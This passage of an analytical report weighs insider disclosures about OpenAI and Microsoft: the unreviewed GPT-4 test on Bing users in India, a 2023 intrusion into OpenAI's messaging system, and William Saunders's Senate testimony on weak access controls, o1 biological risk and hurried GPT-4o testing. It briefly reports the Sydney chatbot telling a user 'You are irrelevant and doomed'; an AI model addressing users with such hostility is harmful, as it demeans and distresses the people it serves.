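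A release from confidentiality would be another good test of whether the signers knew of specific incidents. OpenAI's emails of May 2024 did not go that far, so former employees' silence about incidents after that date proves little. If a court or congressional committee required the signers to answer questions under oath, and several gave dates and named systems, contracts or fear had probably kept them quiet before. If they again spoke only about culture and future risks, it would be more likely that they had known of no incidents.

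The signers' later statements are weaker evidence, because the signers could still be withholding things. In the interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo said that security staff at major AI companies had told him they assumed Chinese intelligence had probably already got in. That would be alarming if true, but it is a suspicion about an ongoing weakness and doesn't specify a date or company.

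Some insiders might not recognize an incident. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, Karl Koch, the nonprofit's founder, discussed a survey of people working at AI companies. About half were unsure whether they could judge how serious a concern at work was, and most did not know their employer's whistleblowing policy. The survey did not cover the signers' reasons, but it suggests that an engineer could notice a missing approval, assume somebody senior had dealt with it, and later say honestly that she knew of nothing to report.

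## Two events that insiders did bring out: the GPT-4 test in India and the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

On the day the right-to-warn letter appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo made a much more specific allegation in The New York Times. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint Microsoft and OpenAI panel for reviewing major models before release. Microsoft denied this, then admitted the main facts. A month later, the newspaper reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and that the company had never announced it. The skipped safety check and the security breach both count as incidents, but it is less clear whether anyone concealed them, and from whom.

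### Complaints from Bing users in India

Microsoft began testing a chatbot called Sydney in India in late 2020, before GPT-4 existed. Microsoft later said that OpenAI shared a much more powerful model with it in the summer of 2022, and that it started looking for ways to use the model in Bing. Nobody has published the exact dates of the GPT-4 test. Kokotajlo placed it in 2022, and one of OpenAI's directors heard about it that December, so it probably took place in the second half of the year.

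On 23 November 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta posted a conversation with Sydney on Microsoft's support forum. Gupta wrote that the chatbot "became rude" after a comparison with a robot named Sofia (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). When Gupta mentioned reporting it, the chatbot's reply included "You are irrelevant and doomed" and a claim that nobody would listen or help. Semafor found another forum user who thought the bot should be removed or completely fixed. The Microsoft representative who answered did not seem to recognize the product and asked whether the problem involved Bing.

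These posts attracted little attention until February 2023, when Microsoft launched its new Bing chatbot to a limited group of users. The journalist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney and declared its love for him. Ben Schmidt, who worked at the data company Nomic, then spotted Gupta's post. Gupta had posted a week before the release of ChatGPT, although Futurism's *Beta Busted* placed the Indian tests shortly after it.

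Mollman could not independently confirm that Gupta's conversation was genuine, but it probably was, because Gupta posted it about three months before Roose and others reported similar replies from a chatbot with the same name. Still, the replies may not have come from GPT-4. Sydney had run on older models, and Microsoft has not identified which users received results from the new one. Kokotajlo said the safety panel learned of the test through a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely. The forum posts fit that description, though nobody has linked a particular complaint to GPT-4.

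### How Microsoft's account changed

Microsoft made four public statements that had a bearing on the test.

| Date | What Microsoft said | GPT-4 in India |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | It had begun testing Sydney, "based on earlier models", in India in late 2020 | Not mentioned |
| October 2023 | It had used the joint review process for several frontier models, including GPT-4 | Not mentioned |
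| 4 June 2024 | The Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model | Denied |
| After 4 June 2024 | Bing had run a small test with an early version of GPT-4, without prior review | Admitted |

The first statement may have been true, since an early version of GPT-4 was arguably an "earlier model" than the one in the new Bing, and Microsoft had started testing Sydney years before. But a reader would have had no reason to suspect that the company had recently added an unreleased OpenAI model to the tests.

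Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of web services, went further that month, writing that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", according to Semafor. He later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases.

In its October 2023 policy statement, Microsoft presented the joint review process as a safeguard and cited GPT-4 as an example of a model that had gone through it. According to the company, the version in the new Bing had done so. However, the statement gave readers the impression that no member of the public had received results from GPT-4 before the panel reviewed it.

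When The New York Times asked about Kokotajlo's account in June 2024, Microsoft's spokesperson Frank Shaw denied it. He said Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, and that a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. The first version of the article, which the NZ Herald reprinted, contains only this denial. Platformer called the India test Kokotajlo's "sole specific complaint" and reported that Microsoft said it had not happened.

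Kokotajlo's evidence looked weak at that point. He worked on governance at OpenAI, not on Bing, and had only heard from others that Microsoft lacked the panel's approval. Even the claim that the test used GPT-4 was something "some OpenAI employees believed".

Microsoft then reversed its denial. In a second statement, Shaw said the company had found after more research that Bing ran "a small flight that mixed in results from an early version" of the model that became GPT-4. A flight is a trial of a new feature on a limited group of users. He added that the panel had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later. The New York Times added the statement to its article, and JL (2024) reproduced the updated text in a blog post dated June 2024.

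Some later coverage misdates Microsoft's reversal. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) puts it after an investigation that The New Yorker published on 7 April 2026, but two members of Congress had already cited the reversal in a letter to OpenAI on 8 August 2024. Microsoft must have changed its account between 4 June and 8 August 2024, probably in June.

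Microsoft's second statement confirmed the most important parts of the allegation, that the tests used GPT-4 and went ahead without review. Kokotajlo had also said that the panel, after learning of the tests, did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely. Shaw's statement about later approval is consistent with this, but nobody has published the panel's records, so outsiders cannot tell how seriously the panel took the complaints from India.

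### Whether the review was required

The review procedures had been in place since 2021, and Microsoft did not claim an exemption in its second statement. It could perhaps have argued that such a small trial needed no review. The panel's rules applied only above a capability threshold, which the two companies did not publish, and a trial on a few users is not a release in the ordinary sense.

The panel's later approval also suggests that the test was its responsibility to review. Approving the test afterward was a poor substitute for reviewing it beforehand, because some users had already received the results. On the available evidence, Microsoft skipped a required safety check, so the test counts as an incident.

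The known harm is slight. Microsoft exposed some people in India to an unreleased model without telling them, and at least one user of the wider tests received hostile messages that may have come from that model. There is no public evidence that anyone suffered lasting harm.

Microsoft also missed a chance to learn from the complaints. Users in India had reported very similar behaviour before Roose's conversation. After that conversation, Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, told Roose that such problems would be "impossible to discover in the lab". If so, a review before the Indian test might not have found them, but a reviewer could have required the Bing team to watch for complaints. Microsoft instead released the chatbot in February and limited the length of conversations only after the problem became embarrassing.

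The reversal is a reason to be careful with other company denials. Shaw may well have believed his first statement, since a spokesperson depends on what colleagues tell him. Microsoft's denial that Shane Jones had found a way past its image filters could be more reliable, because the company said it had tested his technique. But it published no more evidence for that denial than for Shaw's.

### What OpenAI's directors and Altman knew

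OpenAI's directors learned about the India test by chance. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that an employee took Tasha McCauley aside as she left a board meeting in December 2022 and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it.

This account matches one that The Wall Street Journal published in 2025. According to Windows Central, the Journal reported that an employee told an independent director about the test after a board meeting that Altman had attended. The summary of Hagey's book excerpt, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, also includes the claim that he failed to tell the board. These reports probably describe the same conversation and may rely on the same former directors, so they should not count as three separate confirmations. Still, the claim that Altman left the test out of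 his briefing is well supported.

It is less certain that Altman left the test out on purpose. Saying that he failed to tell the board implies that he knew about it, but Madhyamam reported that the test was not disclosed to OpenAI's leadership at the time. If so, he might not have known. None of the published accounts includes a message to Altman about the test, or a witness who says when he found out.

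Altman had probably heard of the India test by the December meeting. At least one employee knew enough to call it a breach, and by Kokotajlo's account the joint panel, which was partly OpenAI's, had learned about it from the complaints. A chief executive would normally be told if his most important partner bypassed their shared safety process. This is an inference, though, and the panel may have learned of the test only after the meeting.

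The directors had a strong claim to know about the safety incident whether or not Altman knew. If he knew, he withheld it from the people who supervised him, and only that would clearly be concealment from the board. If he did not, staff had failed to report it to him, and the board was relying on a badly informed chief executive.

Jacob Hilton, a signatory of the right-to-warn letter who was a researcher at OpenAI when the incident happened, told The New Yorker that "it just was kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam took "it" to mean the incident, but Hilton could also have meant the required review. Either way, he is a second named insider who supports Kokotajlo's basic account.

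Madhyamam also reported that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test. The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (June 2023) gives some support to a broader version of this claim. It cites a Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft went ahead despite warnings that inaccurate and strange answers might take time to reduce. That warning was about using GPT-4 in Bing generally, so it does not establish that anyone at OpenAI knew of the India test in advance.

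McCauley knew about the test by the end of 2022, but the board did not mention it when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. This is not surprising, because directors normally keep company business confidential. The public learned of the test only because Kokotajlo spoke about it in mid-2024, which he could do partly because he had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

Kokotajlo used the test as an example of a wider complaint that, in the newspaper's words, OpenAI's safety procedures "rarely seemed to slow anything down". In 2023 he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety" and spend more on guarding against the risks of AI. Kokotajlo said that Altman claimed to agree but little changed. One skipped review is good evidence that the procedure could fail, but not of how often it did.

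### The letter from Warren and Trahan

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan tried to find out whether there had been other cases. In their letter of 8 August 2024, they asked Altman to provide, by 22 August, "a detailed accounting of all instances" in which OpenAI's products had bypassed safety protocols (Senator Warren's office, 2024).

This question was better than most that Congress put to OpenAI that summer, because a list of dates and products would have shown whether the India test was an exception. The lawmakers also asked when a product could skip review, who could veto a release or overrule a veto, and what threshold required a model to go before the Deployment Safety Board. With those answers, an outsider could have judged whether a particular release had broken the rules.

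Warren and Trahan asked whether OpenAI had changed its procedures since Microsoft's admission, and they cited the hurried testing of GPT-4 Omni as a second reason for concern. They also asked about the anonymous hotline that OpenAI said it had introduced in March 2024, including how many reports it had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had penalized any employees who used it. The summary on Warren's website of The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024) describes the letter as part of an inquiry into whether the federal government needed to intervene.

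The letter mistakenly calls the joint panel OpenAI's safety board, although Microsoft also ran it and had carried out the test. It also wrongly attributes to the open letter a phrase about lost confidence in OpenAI that came from Kokotajlo's farewell email. Neither mistake affects the questions, but it might have been useful to send the questions to Microsoft as well, since OpenAI might not have been able to account for everything Microsoft had tried. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever supplied the list.

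### The theft from OpenAI's messaging system

The New York Times reported the intrusion at OpenAI on 4 July 2024, as Reuters' *OpenAI's internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports* (2024) noted the next day. The Times based its report on two people familiar with the incident, who spoke anonymously because the information was sensitive. It did not say whether they had worked at OpenAI, but they knew what executives had told an internal meeting, so they may well have been current or former employees.

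According to the insiders' account, reprinted in The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not reach the systems where the company built and stored its AI.

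The hacker could have learned something valuable from the engineers' discussions without getting a working model. Using those ideas would still take chips, data and skill, whereas a thief who copies a finished model can run it without paying to train it. Nobody has published the stolen messages or said exactly how many there were, so it is impossible to judge how much a competitor could have learned from them.

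The evidence for the intrusion is good, but weaker than the evidence for the India test. OpenAI's spokesperson and its head of security, Matt Knight, both spoke to The New York Times, and neither disputed the breach in the remarks it printed. But OpenAI does not seem to have published its own account, whereas Microsoft eventually confirmed the India test in a statement. The Times was also suing both companies for copyright infringement, as it disclosed in its reports, which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere. Still, OpenAI had a strong incentive to correct a false story.

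### Whom OpenAI told

OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023. They also informed the board of directors, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). The Star's shorter reprint omits this second detail, so its readers could easily assume that the directors did not know.

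The executives decided against a public announcement because the hacker had not stolen information about customers or partners, the two sources said. They also did not see the theft as a threat to national security, because they believed the hacker was a private individual and knew of no link to a foreign government. OpenAI did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

The argument about customers has some merit. Companies usually announce a breach so that the people affected can protect themselves, and here there was nothing for customers to do. OpenAI did not obviously break a promise to the public by keeping quiet.

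OpenAI's reason for not treating the breach as a threat to national security is weaker. The executives had to guess who the hacker was, and someone with no known ties to a government may still have had some. A private hacker could also have sold the material. The FBI would have been better placed than OpenAI to investigate this, but the company relied on its own belief without asking the authorities to check it.

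OpenAI therefore kept the intrusion from the public and the authorities, but not from its staff or directors. This is a less serious failure of internal oversight than the handling of the India test, because the people responsible for supervising the company had a chance to respond. It still counts as concealment if the public or law enforcement had a right to know. That is arguable, and depends on how dangerous the stolen information could have been, and perhaps on whether a company that warns about the risks of its technology owes the public more openness than an ordinary software business does.

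The breach stayed out of the press for about fifteen months after executives told employees about it at the all-hands meeting. Confidentiality agreements probably helped keep it quiet, and some employees may have agreed with the decision not to disclose it or thought the breach too minor to report. The delay shows that a large group of insiders can know about an event for more than a year without any of them describing it publicly.

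The report of the hack was among the stories that prompted a group of senators to write to Altman about OpenAI's safety practices, according to The Decoder (2024). The senators asked for details of the company's cybersecurity policies and pointed out that it was working with US agencies on tools to protect critical infrastructure.

### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager at OpenAI, worked on preventing future AI systems from causing serious harm. After the breach, he sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. He later said that OpenAI's security was too weak to protect its most important secrets if foreign agents infiltrated the company.

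His argument was about an ongoing weakness, and the intrusion supported it to some extent because an outsider had got into a system that held design details. But according to the two sources, the hacker was not known to have worked for a government and did not reach the most sensitive systems. Someone could therefore see the intrusion as a warning, or as a sign that OpenAI had protected what mattered most.

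OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. He said the company had accused him of leaking other information, and he argued that the dismissal was politically motivated. He alluded to the breach on a podcast before the newspaper reported it, but did not give the details its anonymous sources later supplied.

OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work, though in her printed remarks she did not specify which ones.

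The two sides agree that Aschenbrenner raised security concerns but disagree about whether this contributed to his dismissal. He left about a year after the all-hands meeting, which makes an immediate reprisal for the memo unlikely but does not rule out a lasting grudge. A company can also have a real reason to dismiss someone and be more willing to act on it because he has caused trouble. Internal messages about the decision would be the best evidence, and neither side has made them public.

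Aschenbrenner's case matters even if OpenAI's explanation is correct. He had taken a security concern to the board, which is the kind of internal reporting that companies say they want. Colleagues had no way to check his version, and those who believed it could reasonably have concluded that going to the board was risky.

### How dangerous the stolen information was

No public evidence links the intrusion to any later harm, such as an attack or a competing product. The newspaper reported that some employees feared China could steal technology that might eventually threaten US national security. They worried mainly about what a better-equipped intruder could take in future.

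Industry opinion at the time was that the theft of a current model would not be catastrophic. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, said that if someone else obtained her company's latest technology, it would "probably not" be hugely harmful to society. She thought it might help a bad actor later, but called this very speculative. OpenAI, Anthropic and others had found in studies that their systems were not significantly more dangerous than search engines. If the theft of a whole model would not be catastrophic, the theft of discussions about model design was unlikely to be.

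Others were more worried about future risks. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, argued that even unlikely risks deserve serious attention if their consequences would be severe. On this view, the main lesson of the breach was that OpenAI needed to improve its security before its models became more dangerous, because even a small theft could be evidence of a larger weakness.

Knight said OpenAI had started investing in security years before ChatGPT. In 2024 it set up the Safety and Security Committee, whose members included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency who also joined OpenAI's board. Excluding people because of their nationality would be illegal, and Knight rejected the idea that the company should keep out foreign talent. He acknowledged that hiring the best people from around the world carried some risks.

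These measures do not show how well OpenAI protected its models in 2023. The intruder apparently took only discussions about the technology, but William Saunders later told the Senate that employees could have stolen the models themselves.

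## William Saunders's testimony to the Senate

On 17 September 2024, William Saunders, one of the thirteen signers of the right-to-warn letter, testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. His most concrete claim was that, for long periods, hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen GPT-4. Senator Richard Blumenthal chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley was the senior Republican. The other witnesses were Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher; and David Evan Harris, who had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta.

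Blumenthal had all four witnesses swear to tell the truth before they spoke, according to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024). Knowingly lying to Congress under oath is a crime, so Saunders took a legal risk that Jones and Leike had not. The oath makes it less likely that he invented what he said he had seen, but it does little to show that his predictions are right, since he could sincerely believe them and still be wrong.

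### What Saunders was placed to know

Saunders spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, where he studied ways to help people understand and control AI systems. Leike was his manager for much of that time. Saunders used the company's internal systems, knew what support his team received and heard what colleagues expected of future models. He probably knew much less about what executives told the board. He had left by the time OpenAI tested GPT-4o in the spring of 2024 and announced a new model, o1, a few days before the hearing, though former colleagues may have told him about both.

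The table sorts his main claims. Most come from *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024), and the rest from his answers to senators.

| Claim | Kind | How he could know |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of engineers could have bypassed access controls and taken GPT-4 | Standing weakness | First-hand: he said he could have done it himself |
| OpenAI gave every departing employee a contract that banned criticism | Practice | First-hand for his own contract |
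| OpenAI set release dates first and then decided how much safety work to do | Practice | Three years inside, but he named no release |
| The superalignment team struggled for resources | Practice | First-hand |
| OpenAI might miss dangerous capabilities in future models | Process concern | His own judgement |
| o1 could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat | Published test result | OpenAI had announced it |
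| Someone could plausibly build AGI in as little as three years | Forecast | His own judgement |

His account of the contract is sworn support for what Vox had already shown with documents. The access-control claim was new.

### GPT-4 and the access controls

An AI company can use access controls, or permissions, to let researchers send a model requests and read its answers without letting them copy its weights, the files of numbers that make up the model. Saunders wrote that OpenAI had vulnerabilities that would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" get past these controls and steal its most advanced systems. When he read the statement aloud, he said "employees" instead of "engineers", which could include people in less technical jobs, but he may have misspoken.

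Saunders gave no dates. OpenAI had a version of GPT-4 to share with Microsoft by the summer of 2022, and he left in February 2024, so engineers could have taken GPT-4 at some point in his last year and a half or so there. He did not explain how the bypass worked, which was sensible if it might still have worked. He also did not tell the senators how he knew of it, whether he had reported it, or whether OpenAI had fixed it.

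Saunders described a persistent security weakness but did not allege that anyone had stolen a model. The weakness he described may have been more serious than the 2023 intrusion, in which the hacker never reached the models. But the thief would have had to be someone OpenAI had hired who was willing to risk prison or was under pressure from a foreign government.

The only evidence for the claim is Saunders's sworn testimony. OpenAI does not seem to have publicly confirmed or denied it, or described a fix. Companies rarely discuss security flaws, so its silence is hard to interpret. OpenAI should be able to check the claim easily, because a security team would normally record when it found such a flaw, when it fixed it, and what the access logs showed in between.

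Saunders's account of the flaw has some indirect support. Later in the hearing he said that OpenAI had a goal called "maintaining research velocity" and was reluctant to adopt more secure systems if they would slow researchers down or give them extra work, which is a believable reason for a security hole to stay open. Leike had also put security first in his list of neglected subjects, and Aschenbrenner had sent the board a memo about it. All three thought OpenAI's security was too weak, but only Saunders described this flaw.

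The Decoder noted that in the same week OpenAI introduced a new version of its Safety and Security Committee, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist on its board, with far-reaching powers to monitor safety measures. A stronger committee might improve security in future, but outsiders cannot tell from its creation whether Saunders was right about the past.

It is also unclear whether anyone concealed the flaw. Hundreds of people may have been able to use it without knowing it existed, and executives could not have hidden it if nobody had reported it to them. If executives did know, they had a good reason to keep it from the public until engineers had fixed it. They would have had less reason to keep it from the board, but Saunders did not say what the board knew.

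### The o1 model and biological weapons

Saunders told the senators that o1 was the first system to show steps towards a risk of biological weapons, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI (2024) had already published the same finding, in almost the same words, in its o1 system card of 12 September. Firstpost's *OpenAI's o1 model aka Strawberry can create bioweapons* (2024) also reported it the day before the hearing.

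OpenAI rated the model a "medium" risk in this area, on a scale that runs from low to critical. Its Preparedness Framework allowed it to release only models rated medium or lower. Saunders left out two qualifications that OpenAI had attached to the finding. The company wrote that the risk was limited because such experts already knew a lot about the subject. It also wrote that o1 could not enable non-experts to create a biological threat, because the work required hands-on laboratory skills.

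Saunders said "experts", so he did not misstate the result. But a senator who heard only his account could have become more worried than OpenAI's findings justified.

OpenAI's reassurance about non-experts was open to doubt. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a post on LessWrong, argued that testing whether a model helps trained experts does not show whether it can help a novice. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) If that is right, OpenAI had not fully justified the conclusion that Saunders omitted.

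The company had also called the result a possible "leading indicator of future developments", and within a year it raised its classification by one level. According to *ChatGPT agent*, a safety report on a product that could browse the web and run code, OpenAI decided to treat that launch as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, though it lacked definitive evidence of the danger. This fits the direction Saunders warned about. His statement about o1 was still not a disclosure, because he had left OpenAI seven months before testifying and was repeating what the company had published.

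### The three-year forecast

Saunders used OpenAI's definition of AGI, a highly autonomous system that does better than people at most economically valuable work. He thought it "plausible" that someone could build one in as little as three years, or by September 2027. One of his reasons was o1's result in a computer science competition that he had spent years training for at school. He said the new model had gone from failing to qualify to winning a gold medal.

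At the end of the hearing, Saunders estimated the probability of a slightly different event. He put the chance of something that could be catastrophically dangerous within about three years at 10 per cent or more, and added that it would probably take longer. Three years was therefore the early end of his range, and a system that arrived in 2030 would not contradict his estimate.

Outsiders could learn little from Saunders's forecast about what had happened at OpenAI, but he also said that many people inside the company talked in similar terms. Toner supported this from her own contacts, telling the senators that many people at the leading companies thought they might reach AGI in 10 or 20 years, and that some thought it could be one to three years away. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) concentrated on the difference between how insiders and outsiders discussed AI. The companies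 had publicly announced the goal of building AGI, so the new information was mainly how seriously their staff took it.

Mitchell was more sceptical. She said she did not know what it would mean for an AI system to have human-level intelligence, and suggested that developers build systems for specific tasks, which they could test more rigorously.

### The hurried testing of GPT-4o

In his written statement, Saunders accused OpenAI of having "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" when it tested for dangerous capabilities. He did not name a model. When Blumenthal asked about incentives, Saunders said the problem arose when the company began telling customers that a product would ship by a certain date before it had decided how much safety work to do. He said office politics affected that decision.

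GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is the best-documented example. The evidence comes from a Washington Post report that July, which the Sun Journal reprinted. The report quotes Saunders only from an earlier podcast interview, in which he described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet shipping dates. Its main sources were three other people, all anonymous.

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Despite complaints from employees, testers squeezed the evaluations into one week to meet a launch date the company's leaders had already chosen. OpenAI had invited staff to a party for the product before the testing began. One source said, "We basically failed at the process."

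A representative of the preparedness team, also anonymous, confirmed that the tests had taken place in one week. He said the timing had been "squeezed" but that a week was enough to complete them. His team had begun practice runs a few weeks before the launch and had booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. He had also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed the results and advised the company's leaders, that it would have little time to study them.

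In April the representative and company leaders, including Mira Murati, had agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This fallback plan was a real safeguard, because executives are more likely to act on a bad result if they don't have to cancel a launch. But it worked only if the testers found the problem in time. It also protected the launch date, which matches Saunders's description of a company that chose the date first.

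OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had conducted extensive internal and external tests and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o describes outside testers with expertise in subjects such as biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Their work supports her point about external tests, but it does not show whether a week was long enough for the disputed evaluations.

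Both sides agree that OpenAI tested GPT-4o in a week, but they disagree about whether that was enough time. The employees who complained had expected the model to pass, and nobody has named a test that OpenAI left out or a danger that it missed. A list of the planned and completed tests, or a record of how long the Safety Advisory Group had to review the results before the launch, would be much better evidence than either side's opinion.

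The public learned about the squeeze from insiders about two months after the release. OpenAI's promise to the White House gave outsiders some claim to know that its own staff thought the first run of the new process had gone badly. Once a reporter asked, the representative was frank about this, saying the team was "rethinking our whole way of doing it". DailyAI's *Senate probes OpenAI’s safety and governance after whistleblower claims* (2024) links the newspaper's report to Senator Schatz's letter of July 2024.

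Held said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future. According to the o1 system card, METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, received an early version of the next major model, o1-preview, on 26 August and a later version on 3 September. It tested them until 9 September, so it had two weeks with the first and six days with the second. METR found that they did no better than the best public model on its tasks, but it could not confidently say how capable they might be, for several reasons, including how much the results improved after small changes to the software around the models. More time might have helped, though OpenAI did not say in the card that METR had asked for it.

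### What the senators asked

Blumenthal was the only senator who questioned Saunders, and he did not ask about the access controls, including when the vulnerabilities had existed, whether Saunders had reported them, or whether OpenAI had fixed them. Saunders could probably have answered these questions without explaining how to steal a model. If he had said that he reported the vulnerabilities, his answer would have shown that the company knew about them.

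Blumenthal read out part of Leike's resignation statement and asked the witnesses whether they agreed with it. Saunders said OpenAI was not ready for models that could help novices make biological weapons or carry out unprecedented cyberattacks. He pointed out that users could still jailbreak every existing AI system, meaning they could get it to bypass its safety rules. He was describing risks from future models, and Blumenthal did not press him about past events.

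Toner gave the senators more specific answers. Blumenthal asked what she had in mind when she wrote that her time on OpenAI's board had taught her how fragile internal guardrails are "when money is on the line". She cited the hurried testing of GPT-4o and Microsoft's use of GPT-4 in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. She said the test in India had reached tens of thousands of users.

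Microsoft had called the test small, which could still be true for a search engine with many millions of users. Toner was a director at the time, but she presented both examples as already reported in the press, so it is unclear whether she knew the figure firsthand. The India test, which had been public for three months, was the clearest incident that anyone at the hearing connected with OpenAI.

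Hawley then quoted Sam Altman's earlier testimony that OpenAI tested extensively and brought in outside experts before releasing any new system, and asked Toner whether that was accurate. She replied that the company's activities could accurately be described that way, and that what mattered was how much testing was enough and who decided. Toner had helped to dismiss Altman, and Hawley's question gave her a chance to accuse him of misleading the Senate. She did not take it, which suggests that she was choosing her words carefully and makes her criticisms more credible. She also told Hawley that she could elaborate only as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed.

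Blumenthal also asked the witnesses how the law could protect whistleblowers. Saunders said that employees did not know which part of the government would understand a problem or be able to act on it. He wanted an official point of contact, and legal protection for people who report a risk to society even if they don't suspect a crime. Toner gave the example of someone with a serious concern about an AI model, who would have to guess whether the concern was financial enough for the SEC's protections to apply.

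Mitchell said she had to teach herself when speaking out would break her non-disclosure agreement. She suggested an agency that employees could call with a hypothetical question before taking any risk. Without such an agency, she said, it was "you and you alone" against a rich company's lawyers.

Harris described why some people avoid safety work. Early in his time at Facebook, an acquaintance told him that safety teams could never show results in a performance review, because their only achievement was that something had not happened. Mitchell agreed that the work slowed promotion and kept people at the lower levels of a company. She also said that companies usually left safety staff out of critical decisions about a technology. A safety employee might therefore know exactly what is wrong with a product but never hear what executives decided to do about it.

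## Later accounts from directors, court filings and former staff, 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's directors and top executives were much closer to the company's critical decisions than its safety staff were. From 2024 on, several of them described what they had seen, some under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Their accounts were more specific than those of most former employees. Their most serious claim is that Sam Altman misled colleagues about whether new models had passed a safety review or needed one.

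### What Toner said the board was not told

On 28 May 2024, Helen Toner, who had joined the board in 2021, said on the podcast The TED AI Show that Altman had withheld information from the board for years.

Toner said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers replied for the new board in The Economist that week, writing that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. This may explain why nobody thought to tell the directors, but it does not contradict Toner's account.

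Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, later gave her some support, testifying in May 2026 that the board "voiced extreme concern" about releasing ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. The article dates this concern to when OpenAI was preparing the release, which is hard to reconcile with directors learning of the release from Twitter. Zilis's quoted words would also fit a complaint made afterwards. She works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so she was not a neutral witness.

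Toner also said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. His ownership is not disputed, and OpenAI described it as a temporary arrangement from which he earned nothing. A filing with the SEC shows that he gave up control of the fund in March 2024, but not whether he had told the directors about it. The ownership was a possible conflict of interest and had no direct connection with model safety.

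Finally, she said that Altman had on multiple occasions given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes were working. She did not give dates or name a model in the interview.

Taylor replied that he was disappointed Toner "continues to revisit these issues". He cited WilmerHale's finding that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal, but that finding concerns the old board's motives, not what Altman told it. Toner has never said that a single event led to the dismissal. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her testimony that there was "no one single cause", only a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

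### Sutskever's memo

Before Altman's dismissal, Ilya Sutskever, then still a director, set out his own complaints in a 52-page memo. He began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever about the memo on 1 October 2025, and *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* reproduces parts of the session.

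Sutskever said he wrote the memo because the independent directors, most likely through Adam D'Angelo, had asked him for supporting screenshots. He feared a leak, so he sent it only to D'Angelo, Toner and Tasha McCauley, in a disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about him, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever believed the board should dismiss Altman. He wrote a similar memo about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

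At the trial in May 2026, Sutskever confirmed that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. He had also spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The memo therefore followed long preparation rather than a sudden quarrel, but after a year of building a case he may also have stopped looking for innocent explanations.

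The memo's main weakness is that so much of it came from one person, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots came from her. He wrote that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, based on Murati's description of a conversation with Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. He never asked Lightcap about it. Murati was also his source for the claim that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not checked this with Brockman, Sutskever said it had not occurred to him.

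Sutskever testified, "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me." He therefore can't independently confirm her account on the points where he relied on her.

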